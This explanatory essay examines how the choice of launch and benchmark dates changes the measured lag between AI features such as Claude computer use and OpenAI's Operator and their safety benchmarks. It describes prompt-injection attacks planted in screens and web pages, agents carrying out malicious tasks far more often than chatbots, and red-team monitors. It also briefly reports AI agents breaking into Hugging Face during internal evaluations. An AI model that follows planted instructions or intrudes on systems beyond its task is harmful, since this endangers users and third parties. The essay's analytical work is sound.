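# How the choice of dates changes the measured lag between AI feature launches and their safety benchmarks

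## What the lag measures and which choices it depends on

AI developers keep adding features to their products, such as the ability to read images, hold a spoken conversation or operate a desktop computer. Researchers build public tests, called safety benchmarks, for the harms that such features might cause. The lag is the number of days from a feature's launch to the release of its benchmark, and people who argue about AI policy want to know whether it is growing or shrinking. A launch usually has several dates, and so does a benchmark, so the measured lag can move by months or change sign depending on which dates an analyst picks.

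### Public benchmarks and private tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Most benchmarks measure skill, so a more capable model does better, but a safety benchmark measures the potential for harm, so a more capable model can do worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, yet an assessor may judge it worse on safety because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

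The lag concerns only dedicated safety benchmarks, which are reusable public tests built to measure harm or misuse through one particular kind of feature. This excludes the private testing that developers do before a release, when their staff and invited outsiders run internal evaluations and attack the model to find its weak points, a practice called red-teaming. Developers know the results of these tests but outsiders often don't, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the gaps that leave policymakers short of evidence.

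Developers publish some of the results, usually in a system card, which is a report on the safety testing of a model or product. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards more broadly, as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. A single product can have its own card, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has one for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 and another for GPT-6 Cyber. So a feature may have a long record of testing and still have no dedicated benchmark, because nobody outside the company can rerun those tests on a rival's product.

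### Why a test for chat can miss the harm

New features need their own safety benchmarks, even though benchmarks for chatbots already exist, partly because actions are harder to undo than sentences. A filter can catch a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, but a sent email can't be unsent and some payments can't be reversed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, make this point about agents, meaning models that take actions with tools, and add that an agent can compound the damage over a long series of steps. Agents also read web pages, emails and documents as they work. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these, or in an image or a sound file, and the agent may carry them out without its user knowing.

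Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, compared how often models fulfill malicious requests as chatbots and as agents. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 ordinary malicious requests, such as writing a fake news story. They gave each model these requests twice, once as a chatbot and once with a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) that allowed it to use a computer's command line and the internet. Claude 4 Sonnet fulfilled 4% of the requests as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, while Llama 3.3 70B fulfilled 10% and 44%.

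As a product feature, "computer use" means that a model operates a desktop or browser through screenshots, clicks and typing, but those agents typed commands into a terminal. CUAHarm has another 52 tasks that involve attacking or sabotaging a computer, such as switching off its firewall, and a script checks whether the firewall is off. Tian and colleagues tested these tasks with both kinds of control. GPT-5 completed 42% through the terminal and 21% through the graphical interface, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65% to 17%, partly because agents using the mouse opened the wrong application and got stuck in it. A terminal test would therefore have overstated what these models could do by clicking. A chat test is also inaccurate, because it understates what they will do with tools.

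According to *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), earlier research on image safety mostly tested whether a picture could get a model to produce harmful output. *MMA-SafetyBench* instead tests whether something on the screen, such as a forged alert in the last frame of a video, can redirect what an agent does. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every user instruction is harmless, and the harm comes from what the agent encounters while carrying it out. A benchmark made of harmful prompts can't detect this, because there is no harmful prompt for the model to refuse. The gap is even clearer with speech, because a transcript leaves out the voice. A text test would therefore pass a model that imitated a real person without permission.

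Chat tests still have some value, because a request for bomb-making instructions is much the same whether someone types it or says it aloud. The case for dedicated benchmarks depends on the harms a feature adds to those already found in chat.

### The subtraction

Let F be the date of the feature's launch and B the date of the benchmark. The lag, in days, is

L = B − F

L is positive when people could use the feature before a dedicated public benchmark existed, and negative when the benchmark came first.

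Suppose a company opens a screen-reading assistant to a few hundred invited users on 1 March and sells the finished product to the public on 1 September. On 30 May, a university group posts a safety benchmark for assistants of this kind. An analyst who counts from the March release gets L = 90 days, meaning people used the assistant for three months before a dedicated test existed. An analyst who counts from the September release gets L = −94 days, meaning the test was ready three months early. The analysts agree on every date, but their results differ by 184 days, the time between the two releases.

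Companies use the names of release stages loosely, but four are common. An announcement is the developer's first public statement that a feature exists or is coming, whether or not anyone can use it yet. A research preview is an early release that the developer labels unfinished and often limits by plan, country or invitation. A beta is open to some or all customers, but the developer does not yet treat it as finished. General availability begins when the developer drops the preview or beta label and offers the feature as a finished product.

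Features don't always go through these stages in order. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Features overview*, a research preview is a narrower kind of beta, a feature may enter at any stage and skip others, and a beta may go out with no public announcement. Google Cloud calls its early stage "Preview" and says it lasts about six months on average, so measuring from general availability instead of preview shortens the lag by about six months for a typical product there. Some features stay in beta much longer. Anthropic still classed computer use as a beta in June 2026, so under a strict general-availability rule it had no launch date and no lag. Statisticians call such a case censored because the event had not happened when the data were collected, though it still might.

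Anthropic's *Beta headers* explains that the name of a beta feature normally ends in the beta's release date, as in "context-management-2025-06-27". Developers who want to try the feature must send this name with each request.

### Four choices

In the invented example, the lag depends on which event counts as the launch. Counting from the first preview makes sense to someone worried about misuse, because even a few hundred users can include a malicious one. Someone worried about harm to the general public has more reason to count from general availability, when most people get access.

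The analyst also has to decide what counts as the arrival of the benchmark. The earliest option is usually the preprint date, when the first version of the paper appeared on arXiv, a public server where researchers can post papers before peer review. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a review of 80 benchmarks for agents, drew its candidates from arXiv partly because papers on agents typically appear there well before formal publication. A much stricter option is the adoption date, when someone other than the benchmark's creators first reports results on it in a system card, test suite or leaderboard. Using the adoption date instead of the preprint date can lengthen the measured lag but cannot shorten it.

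The lag also depends on the matching rule, which decides which benchmark belongs to which feature. Specialists disagree even about which benchmarks test agents in general. The comparison table in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* includes R-Judge, a text-only set of 569 risky tasks, among existing agent benchmarks. Li and colleagues leave R-Judge out of their core list of 40 because they consider it a resource for evaluators rather than a test of how an agent behaves. An analyst who accepts a text-only set as a test for computer use may get a much earlier B than one who requires screenshots.

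The last choice is whether to let a prototype set F, meaning a research system that showed a capability before any company sold it as a feature. If a prototype sets F, the lag gets longer, and a benchmark that seemed early may turn out to be late. A laboratory demonstration with no users exposes hardly anyone to harm, which is a reason not to count it. But once the demonstration is public, benchmark builders can see what is coming and start work, so there is some reason to count it when measuring how quickly they respond.

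Even with only two options for each of the four choices, a single feature can have up to sixteen different lags, all arithmetically correct.

### Why people want the number

Measuring the lag seems useful for assessing two opposite accounts of AI safety. In the first, companies release features faster than anyone can build tests for them, and new kinds of harm reach the public unexamined. In the second, evaluation is catching up because benchmark builders now respond within weeks or have a benchmark ready before launch. A long or growing lag would fit the first account, and a shrinking lag would fit the second.

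In July 2026, testers gave the first account a good deal of support in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some reported having far less time with new models before release, in certain cases days instead of weeks. They also described sharing a single access point that limits how many requests they can send, which makes large evaluations hard to finish before launch.

This testimony is about testers' working time, and the documented cases vary more than it suggests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects public statements on how long outside evaluators had each model. The evaluation group METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for 7 days in early 2025, then got GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the European Union's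 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The list is a rough guide, because an AI model did the research, miclchen only spot-checked it, and many developers never disclose how long evaluators had.

Testers' complaints about short testing time are a reason to care about the lag, but they don't measure it, because testing time and the lag are different quantities. A tester who gets three days with a new model and runs a two-year-old benchmark is rushed, but the lag is about minus 730 days. Conversely, a company may spend months testing a feature privately while no public benchmark for it exists.

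A short lag does not show that a benchmark is good, since a weak test released a week after a launch would also have a short lag. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% cover only risks that their authors had defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety mainly to a pass or fail rate, without accounting for how severe a failure would be. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10.

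A preprint date also doesn't show that anyone ever ran the benchmark, a weakness that using the adoption date partly fixes. No choice of dates accounts for private work. For example, outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before OpenAI launched it on 13 May, but any lag computed for that model's features leaves out this testing.

### No published series

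Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this lag. Six searches up to early December 2026, four on arXiv and two on the wider web, found none. Li and colleagues did part of the work by counting agent-safety benchmarks, and their count rises from 2 in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, but they did not compare the benchmarks with product launches.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) measures a related delay, which is how far the models tested in academic AI evaluation papers trail the best models of the time. The median paper was about 10 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models gain around 12.5 points a year, so the gap is roughly ten months. This is a delay in which models researchers test, however, and a paper with a long delay may still use a benchmark that came out before the product.

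*SoK* (2026) is closer in method. It traces how AI systems came to find and repair security flaws in software, and counts the months between the first system to reach a given level and the first one open to the public. At one high level, it puts the delay at no more than 7 months for capable work and 9 for expert work. The paper also repeats the analysis under four standards of evidence to see which answers would change. None of its answers depended on benchmark scores or inferred values, except the results on repairs by open-weight models (those that anyone can download), which were already marked as inferred.

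## Dating the launch, from first announcement to general availability

Developers have more control over F, the launch date, than over any other part of the lag. They decide when to announce a feature, who gets access first and when to call it finished. At least six events can count as the launch. Which one makes sense depends on who can use the feature by then, whom it can harm and whether outside researchers can test it.

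### Six possible launch events

The earliest event is usually an announcement or a demonstration. Nobody outside the company can use the feature yet, so customers can't misuse it or suffer from its mistakes. Outside researchers can't test it either and have to rely on what the developer shows them. Solaiman (2023) warned in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that developers of closed systems can choose which samples to show, for example only animals and human silhouettes.

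A system without customers can still do harm, though. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. According to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that the main driver was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. That model had no launch date, so no choice of F would capture the exposure.

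Next, the developer may give invited testers access. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to invited organizations only, for defensive security work. At this stage few people can misuse a feature, and only researchers the developer chooses can test it. The date this stage starts is also hard to find. When Anthropic announced computer use in October 2024, it named six companies, including Asana and Canva, that had already begun to try it, and said that the US and UK government safety institutes had tested the new model before release. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives no access date for any of them.

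A paid research preview is open to anyone who pays and meets the developer's conditions. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that fills in forms and orders groceries in its own web browser, as a preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Pro cost $200 a month, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s Operator reaches more global markets amid growing competition*. Operator could also affect people who weren't using it, because it could place orders and send emails on real websites, although OpenAI had trained it to ask the user first. Researchers who paid could test it, but only through a website. Solaiman notes that this kind of access mostly limits outsiders to simple probing. Access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model, allows more extensive testing.

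Anthropic used the same label, "research preview", for the invitation-only Mythos Preview, so an analyst has to check who had access rather than rely on the label.

A public beta is usually the first stage at which outside researchers can run large automated tests without asking permission. Any developer with an account can build on the feature, and its mistakes can reach those developers' customers.

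General availability may widen access very little, since anyone who wanted the beta could already have it. It has more effect on who is willing, or allowed, to rely on the feature. When computer use became generally available, Anthropic also made it eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. A hospital could now use it with patient records, so the feature could harm patients who had never heard of it. Researchers gain less, mainly an interface that should change less often.

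Finally, the developer may switch the feature on by default. People no longer have to choose it and may use it without noticing. Researchers can then test it as part of the ordinary product, though they may struggle to isolate its effects.

A feature can also become the default in one product while it is still a research preview in another. Fast mode, which makes Claude answer more quickly at a higher price, became the default for Max plan subscribers in the coding tool Claude Code on 28 May 2026, when it was still a research preview on the API, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Fast mode hardly needs its own safety benchmark, but a riskier feature could also become a default in one product before leaving research preview in another.

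Sometimes several of these events fall on one day. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces the payment feature ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with the tag "GA", for general availability. The choice of launch event makes little difference for a feature like that, but it matters much more for computer use and Operator.

| Launch event | Claude computer use | OpenAI's Operator |
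|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 October 2024 | 23 January 2025 |
| Invited testers | Before 22 October 2024, no date given | No date given |
| Paid research preview | None | 23 January 2025 |
| Public beta | 22 October 2024 | None |
| General availability | 19 August 2026 | Never under that name |
| On by default | No | No |

### Computer use: 666 days in beta

Anthropic announced computer use and opened its public beta on the same day, through its own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It described the feature as experimental and error-prone. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, while people generally score 70 to 75%.

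The model that ran computer use, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a finished product from the start. Amazon (2024) announced that the model was generally available on its service and that computer use was in public beta there. An analyst who used the model's status instead of the feature's would date general availability nearly two years too early.

Developers using the beta also had to provide their own computer for Claude to operate and send Claude screenshots of it, as the programmer Willison (2024) explained on the beta's first day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Operator needed no such setup, so non-programmers who could pay for it got an agent of this kind 93 days after programmers did.

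Anthropic kept changing the tool during the beta. On 24 February 2025 it added commands for scrolling, waiting, triple-clicking and holding down a key. A later version has the date 24 November 2025 in its name. Anthropic's release notes are a safer source of launch dates than such names, which can be weeks or months too early. The February 2025 version of computer use required a beta name ending in "2025-01-24", which is 31 days before the launch. For message threads, a feature for long conversations, the date in the name is 82 days before the launch.

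Computer use left beta on 19 August 2026, 666 days after the beta opened. Developers no longer had to send a beta name with each request. Claude could now take several actions in one turn instead of needing a separate model call for each, so tasks finished sooner. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes a customer whose agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems, and whose longest claims task went from 32 minutes to 13 with the new tool. The comparison suggests that this customer was already doing real work with the beta.

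Anthropic added a browser tool on the same day. The ordinary computer use tool works from a screenshot and clicks on a position in it. The browser tool also reads the structure of a web page, so it can pick out a particular field or button. It can also manage tabs and, if the developer allows it, upload files.

There are some reasons to think this was no longer the feature that Anthropic launched in 2024. Anthropic had retired the original model 295 days earlier. It had also finished a new version of the tool rather than the old ones, which stayed available as betas. Later models, starting with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, reject the old tool on Anthropic's API and on Google Cloud, so a benchmark written for the beta needs new connecting code before it can test them.

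But Claude still looks at screenshots, clicks and types, and someone who planted malicious instructions on a screen in 2024 could try the same attack in 2026. That seems enough to treat computer use as a single feature. The browser tool is a better candidate for its own launch date. It reads parts of a page that a screenshot may not show, and a benchmark that puts its attacks only in visible content would not test those parts.

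The general availability date of 19 August 2026 applies only to Anthropic's own API. The new tools reached Google Cloud a day later. In November 2026, customers on Amazon's service were still using the older tool with the newest models, so the new tools were arguably not yet generally available to them.

For computer use, then, the choice between the two main dates decides whether almost two years' worth of benchmarks count as late or early.

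### Operator: absorbed before it was finished

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described it at the time as a "research preview" of the company's first agent. On 21 February, 29 days later, OpenAI extended it to Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan and other countries. It was not yet available in the European Union, Switzerland or Norway, according to *OpenAI rolls out its AI agent, Operator, in several countries* (2025).

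In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said it would first learn from a small group of users, then extend Operator to its Plus, Team and Enterprise plans and build it into ChatGPT once it was confident that this was safe at scale. It also planned to offer developers the underlying model through the API.

On 17 July 2025, 175 days after launching Operator as a research preview, OpenAI merged it into a new product, ChatGPT agent, and said Operator's website would close within weeks. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got ChatGPT agent that day, and Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August. OpenAI's launch post and release notes do not record Operator leaving research preview, so OpenAI apparently retired it without making it generally available under its own name.

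The strictest way to handle Operator is to say that it has no general availability date and treat it as a censored case, but this excludes a capability that OpenAI went on selling to far more people. Another option is to treat ChatGPT agent as a new feature launched in July 2025. This leaves out the 175 days in which people were already using much the same thing, and it would let any developer restart the measured lag by renaming a feature.

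The best option is probably to follow the capability from one product to the next. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new product included Operator's core functionality. The earliest public access then stays at 23 January 2025. General availability falls on 17 July 2025, when the notes list the agent as available with no preview label, or on 8 August if all paid plans must be included.

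Tracking a capability across products is harder when the successor can do more. ChatGPT agent could also use connected sources such as a user's email and documents. Someone studying attacks through email should measure the lag from July 2025, when that ability launched, but keep the January date for web browsing.

The successor may also do less than the product it replaced. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. A help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now says that ChatGPT agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, and to a separate cloud browser for some web tasks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user reports that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but got stuck at the login because it had no way to hand control back to the user. One forum post is weak evidence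 about a whole product, but it is a reason to check whether the new agent can act inside a logged-in account. If it can't, it also can't do some of the worst things that Operator could have done, and it shouldn't automatically be given Operator's launch date.

Public records of AI products don't solve this problem. In the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of agents, the entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* dates computer use from its beta. In the later edition, the entry *ChatGPT Agent* gives the date as 17 July 2025, and Operator is not listed, even among the products the researchers considered and rejected. That edition covers products publicly accessible at the end of 2025, and Operator had been absorbed into ChatGPT Agent by then. A catalogue compiled this way will tend to omit features that no longer exist under their original names, along with their earlier dates.

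The same edition can also mislead in the other direction. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* gives the release date as 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was only a chatbot. Using that date for the launch of ChatGPT's ability to act on websites would put it 960 days before ChatGPT agent launched. The index is right about both products, but it records product release dates, and measuring the lag requires feature launch dates.

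### Earliest public access or general availability

Most of the disagreement is over whether to date the launch from the first day members of the public could use the feature or from the day the developer called it finished.

The main argument for the earliest date is that harm becomes possible then. The precautions Anthropic took with its computer use beta support this. It warned users about prompt injection (attacks that use planted instructions). Because a US election was two weeks away, it also watched for election-related activity and steered Claude away from posting on social media or registering web domains.

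Outside testing becomes possible on the same day, as Willison's first-day report shows. Researchers who want to build a benchmark can then see what the feature does, so it is fair to measure how long they take from that date. The date is also easy to find, since companies want people to know they can sign up.

The best objection to this rule is that it counts a testing period as a delay. Anthropic argued for releasing computer use while its models were still fairly weak, so that it could start working on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". If a beta exists partly to find problems, a benchmark published during the beta is on time.

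Counting from the earliest access can also make a cautious company look bad. Suppose one company opens a feature to a few hundred paying users in January and to everyone in July. A rival keeps the same feature secret until July, then opens it to everyone. A benchmark for both comes out in August. The cautious company has a lag of seven months and the rival has a lag of one, even though the cautious company gave outsiders an extra half-year to look for problems.

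This is a good reason not to judge the developer by the lag, but a weaker reason to change the date, because the first company's users spent seven months with a feature that had no public safety benchmark. Those users were few, which affects how much harm to expect, so an analyst could report their number next to the lag.

One argument for dating the launch from general availability is scale, since a feature is less dangerous when a few thousand enthusiasts use it on test machines than when insurers and hospitals build it into their daily work. The feature also tends to be more stable by then, so a benchmark released at that point is less likely to need rewriting after the next update. Finally, the developer has made a claim that others can hold it to. OpenAI said that it would expand Operator only when it was confident about safety, so it seems reasonable to ask whether a public test existed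 by the time it was confident.

That claim often comes with little evidence. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that the developers of 25 of 30 widely used agents had published no internal safety results, and that only four of the agents had their own system card. For most of these products, outsiders can infer almost nothing from the word "available" about what the developer tested.

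A more serious problem is that the developer decides when to stop calling a feature a beta, and each extra day of beta shortens the measured lag by a day. Suppose two companies release identical features to the public on the same day, and a benchmark follows 200 days later. The lag is 200 days if a company calls its feature finished immediately, but −100 days if it keeps the "beta" label for 300 days. The company with the longer beta then seems to have had a safety benchmark more than three months before launch, even though both companies' users had the same access and faced the same risks.

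There is no sign that Anthropic kept computer use in beta to shorten the lag measured from general availability. The feature was slow and unreliable at first, which could explain the beta label. But a measure shouldn't depend on companies having good motives, and if people began to judge developers by this lag, the easiest way to improve it would be to keep the label on for longer.

The label is also a weaker guide to scale than it seems. Fast mode was on by default for a whole group of subscribers while it was still a preview, and some previews never become finished products. The date of earliest public access is therefore the better starting point for questions about exposure. General availability is a useful second date, especially for readers interested in hospitals, banks and other organizations that wait for a finished product.

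### Recording several dates

An analysis can keep all of these dates. Researchers who study how companies release AI models faced a similar problem some years ago, and their records have gradually become more detailed.

Solaiman's 2023 paper was an early attempt to get past the debate over "open" versus "closed" models. It sorts releases into six levels, from most closed to most open. The first is fully closed systems, which only the developer can study. Next are staged releases, models the developer hosts on a website, models available through an API, and models anyone can download. The last is fully open systems, which include their training data and other components. Each step toward openness allows more outside research but leaves the developer less able to limit misuse.

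The levels describe how much access people have, but they show less clearly when that access changed. Solaiman places each system according to its original release. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, appears as a staged release, although by 2023 anyone could download it. The image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted service and moved to an API seven months later. Those changes matter most for measuring a lag, because a researcher who needed an API couldn't have started on the original release date.

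Developers don't always control the timing, either. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. A record based on Stability AI's plans would have the wrong date for when the company lost control of the model.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between availability, meaning that a developer has released a system, and access, meaning that people have what they need to use it. Access depends on resources such as money and hardware, on how easy the system is to use, and on whether it suits the user's task and language. For instance, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips.

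The distinction between availability and access also applies to product features. Computer use was available to any developer in October 2024, but people who couldn't set up a machine for it had no real access. Price and country limited access to Operator. An analyst who worries about skilled attackers can reasonably date the launch from availability, while one who worries about ordinary people handing their accounts to an agent should use the date when an ordinary person could do so.

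Commey (2026) proposes that researchers record four milestones for each model: the announcement, the day people can use it on the developer's servers, the day they can download the weights, and the day a particular kind of user can put it to use. The last milestone has no single date, because a national laboratory will get a large model running sooner than a small hospital will.

Commey's mathematical model treats that delay separately for each group. Counting from the day of release, group i can first use the capability at

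min(Tᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is how long the group needs to get an adequate substitute another way, such as from a competitor's model, and ℓᵢ is how long it needs to put the released weights to use. If a hospital needs nine months to install the model but can buy something comparable after four, it has the capability after four months.

In five real releases, the gap between milestones ranged from no days to several months. OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made the hosted model available at once, then released the weights 11 days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day of the announcement. Even a short gap can be misleading, because most people can't easily run a model as large as Kimi K3 after downloading it. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialized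 AI chips. Commey chose these cases to illustrate different patterns, and five examples can't show how common each pattern is.

The proposal concerns models that people can download, so it needs some adapting for features such as computer use, whose developers do not release the weights. The date of general availability can replace the download milestone, and hosted access can be split into the first preview and the first open beta. The fourth milestone works well for these features. Operator's capabilities reached US Pro subscribers on 23 January 2025, Canadian Pro subscribers on 21 February, US Plus subscribers on 17 July and universities with an Edu plan on 8 August. The lag for the same benchmark would be 197 days longer if measured from the first of these dates rather than the last.

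Several dates per feature also give an analyst more chances to pick a flattering one, so it helps to name the main date before looking at any benchmarks. The dates also have to be exact. Staufer and colleagues aimed to record releases to the nearest month, which is fine for describing a market. But both of Kimi K3's dates fall in July 2026, so a monthly record would omit the 11 days between them.

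## Dating the benchmark, from preprint to use by others

A benchmark can be even harder to date than a launch. It often comes from a small research team, which may post a paper in July, upload the data in the autumn and see somebody else use the test a year later. At least seven events can count as B, the benchmark date. They don't always happen in the order below, and many benchmarks never reach the last few.

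| Event | What the date establishes | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Private test in a system card | The developer had run some test by then | The card, including any dated additions |
| First arXiv version | The authors had written up the test | The version history on the paper's arXiv page |
| Release of data and code | Outsiders could run the test | The file history on GitHub or Hugging Face |
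| Peer-reviewed publication | Reviewers had accepted the paper | The conference proceedings |
| Inclusion in a shared test suite | Someone had made the test work on common software | The suite's change log |
| First use by a developer | A company thought the result worth publishing | System cards, read in date order |
| Public leaderboard | Someone was comparing several models on the test | Archived copies of the page |

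BrowserART is a useful example because several of its dates are on record. It contains 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, such as emailing a named person to trick them into revealing their social security number. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. BrowserART arrived either shortly before Anthropic launched computer use or half a year after, depending on which event an analyst dates it from and which source they trust.

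### Private tests make the lag zero or negative

The earliest possible date for a test is the day a developer first ran it in private. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes several such tests. OpenAI collected 31 situations in which planted instructions had worked on earlier versions of the model. They worked on the unprotected model in 62% of these situations and on the final version in 23%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked the user for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also built a monitor that pauses Operator when it detects a suspicious instruction on the screen, and it caught all but one of 77 attempted attacks.

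OpenAI published Operator's system card on 23 January 2025, the day it launched the product. If the card counts as the benchmark, the lag is zero. If the analyst uses the dates OpenAI ran the tests, the lag is negative, because the tests came before the launch. Any developer that tests a product before releasing it will almost always get a zero or negative lag, however many test cases it wrote, so a lag measured this way can't show whether testing is keeping up.

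There is still a case for counting private tests, since they can protect users in a way that an unread paper can't. OpenAI's staff attacked the model first, and the company added protections in response. It then brought in outside testers from twenty countries. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share its monitor caught from 79% to 99% within a day. A measure that leaves out these tests will make a careful developer look less prepared than it was.

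But outsiders can't check whether the 31 situations were hard, so it seems better to leave private tests out of B and mention them next to the result.

A developer can also publish a test that anyone can run. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, did so in November 2025 with BrowseSafe, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Such a benchmark should be counted, because outsiders can run it on other companies' agents, but its maker controls both the product's launch date and the benchmark's publication date. A company could hold back a finished benchmark until launch day to get a lag of zero, or fill it with attacks that its own product already resists. An analyst who counts such benchmarks should record who published them, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on developers' own benchmarks.

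### Submission date, announcement date and arXiv number

Most analysts would probably start from the first arXiv version, which has both a submission date, when the authors upload the paper, and an announcement date, when arXiv makes it public. The paper's number, such as 2410.13886 for BrowserART, begins with the year and month of the announcement.

arXiv usually announces a paper soon after it is submitted. Its help page *Availability of submissions* gives a deadline of 14:00 US Eastern time on weekdays, with announcements at 20:00 from Sunday to Thursday. A paper submitted just before Monday's deadline becomes public about six hours later, while one submitted just after Friday's deadline becomes public on Monday evening, about 78 hours later. Holidays and moderators' checks can lengthen the delay, occasionally by weeks.

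arXiv assigns the number at announcement and does not backdate it, so a paper submitted at the end of a month may get the next month's number. CUAHarm, the benchmark of malicious computer tasks, shows how easily this could happen. Tian and colleagues submitted the first version on Thursday 31 July 2025. If they did so after 14:00, arXiv would have announced it on Sunday 3 August, with an August number.

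A few days matter for BrowserART, unlike for a benchmark with a lag of two years, because it appeared less than two weeks before Anthropic launched computer use on 22 October 2024. (Whether a browser benchmark should count for desktop control is a separate problem.) Hugging Face's page for *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* gives its publication date as 11 October 2024, and Kumar and colleagues' project page at Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the work, has the same date. That was a Friday, so arXiv could not have announced the paper before Sunday 13 October. The second version is dated 21 October, and authors can't replace a paper before arXiv has announced it, so the first version was public by then.

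The lag is −11 days measured from submission and between −9 and −1 days measured from arXiv's announcement. All of these put the benchmark first, but by 11 days at most. Had Anthropic launched computer use on 15 October instead, the lag would have been −4 days from submission and between −2 and +6 days from announcement.

The submission date is more practical than the announcement date, because arXiv lists it for every version on the paper's page. The announcement date is a better guide to when outsiders could read the paper. When a feature launches within a week or so of the benchmark, an analyst should try to find both dates, and should hesitate to say whether the feature or the benchmark came first if the two dates give different orders.

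The date under a paper's title can be unreliable. According to arXiv's *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*, some authors use a command that inserts the current date there. arXiv doesn't keep the finished PDF for long and rebuilds it from the authors' files on request, so the inserted date can change from one download to another. arXiv treats the stamp in the left margin as definitive, but each stamp applies to only one version of the paper. Someone who took BrowserART's date from the margin of the second version would be ten days late.

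### How citations move a benchmark's date

It is tempting to collect dates from the reference lists of recent papers, which cover dozens of benchmarks at once. This works badly.

The BrowserART paper had a new title, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, when it appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that opened on 24 April. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset for predicting which actions on a website are risky, lists the 2024 and 2025 titles as separate works. It cites the 2025 title for the benchmark in its table of earlier datasets, and the 2024 title elsewhere for a point about malicious users. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also dates BrowserART to 2025.

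An analyst working from these lists might count BrowserART twice. A worse mistake would be to date it by the conference, 195 days after the preprint. The benchmark would then come 184 days after the launch of computer use, instead of 11 days before it.

Citations can also misdate benchmarks that never changed their titles. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmful tasks on websites, dates AgentDojo to November 2024. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist planted instructions. Its arXiv number, 2406.13352, is based on the month of first announcement, so arXiv announced it no later than June 2024. Computer use launched between June and November, so the citation makes AgentDojo appear to come after the launch when it came about four months before.

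The same reference list has other shifts of this kind:

| Work cited | Month in its arXiv number | Month in the citation |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| ToolEmu | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| AgentDojo | June 2024 | November 2024 |
| WildGuard | June 2024 | December 2024 |

The most likely explanation is that the citations give the date of each paper's latest revision. This is reasonable in scholarship, since readers should consult the newest version. But a revision can't be older than the original, so lags calculated from these citations will tend to be too long, especially for benchmarks whose authors kept improving them.

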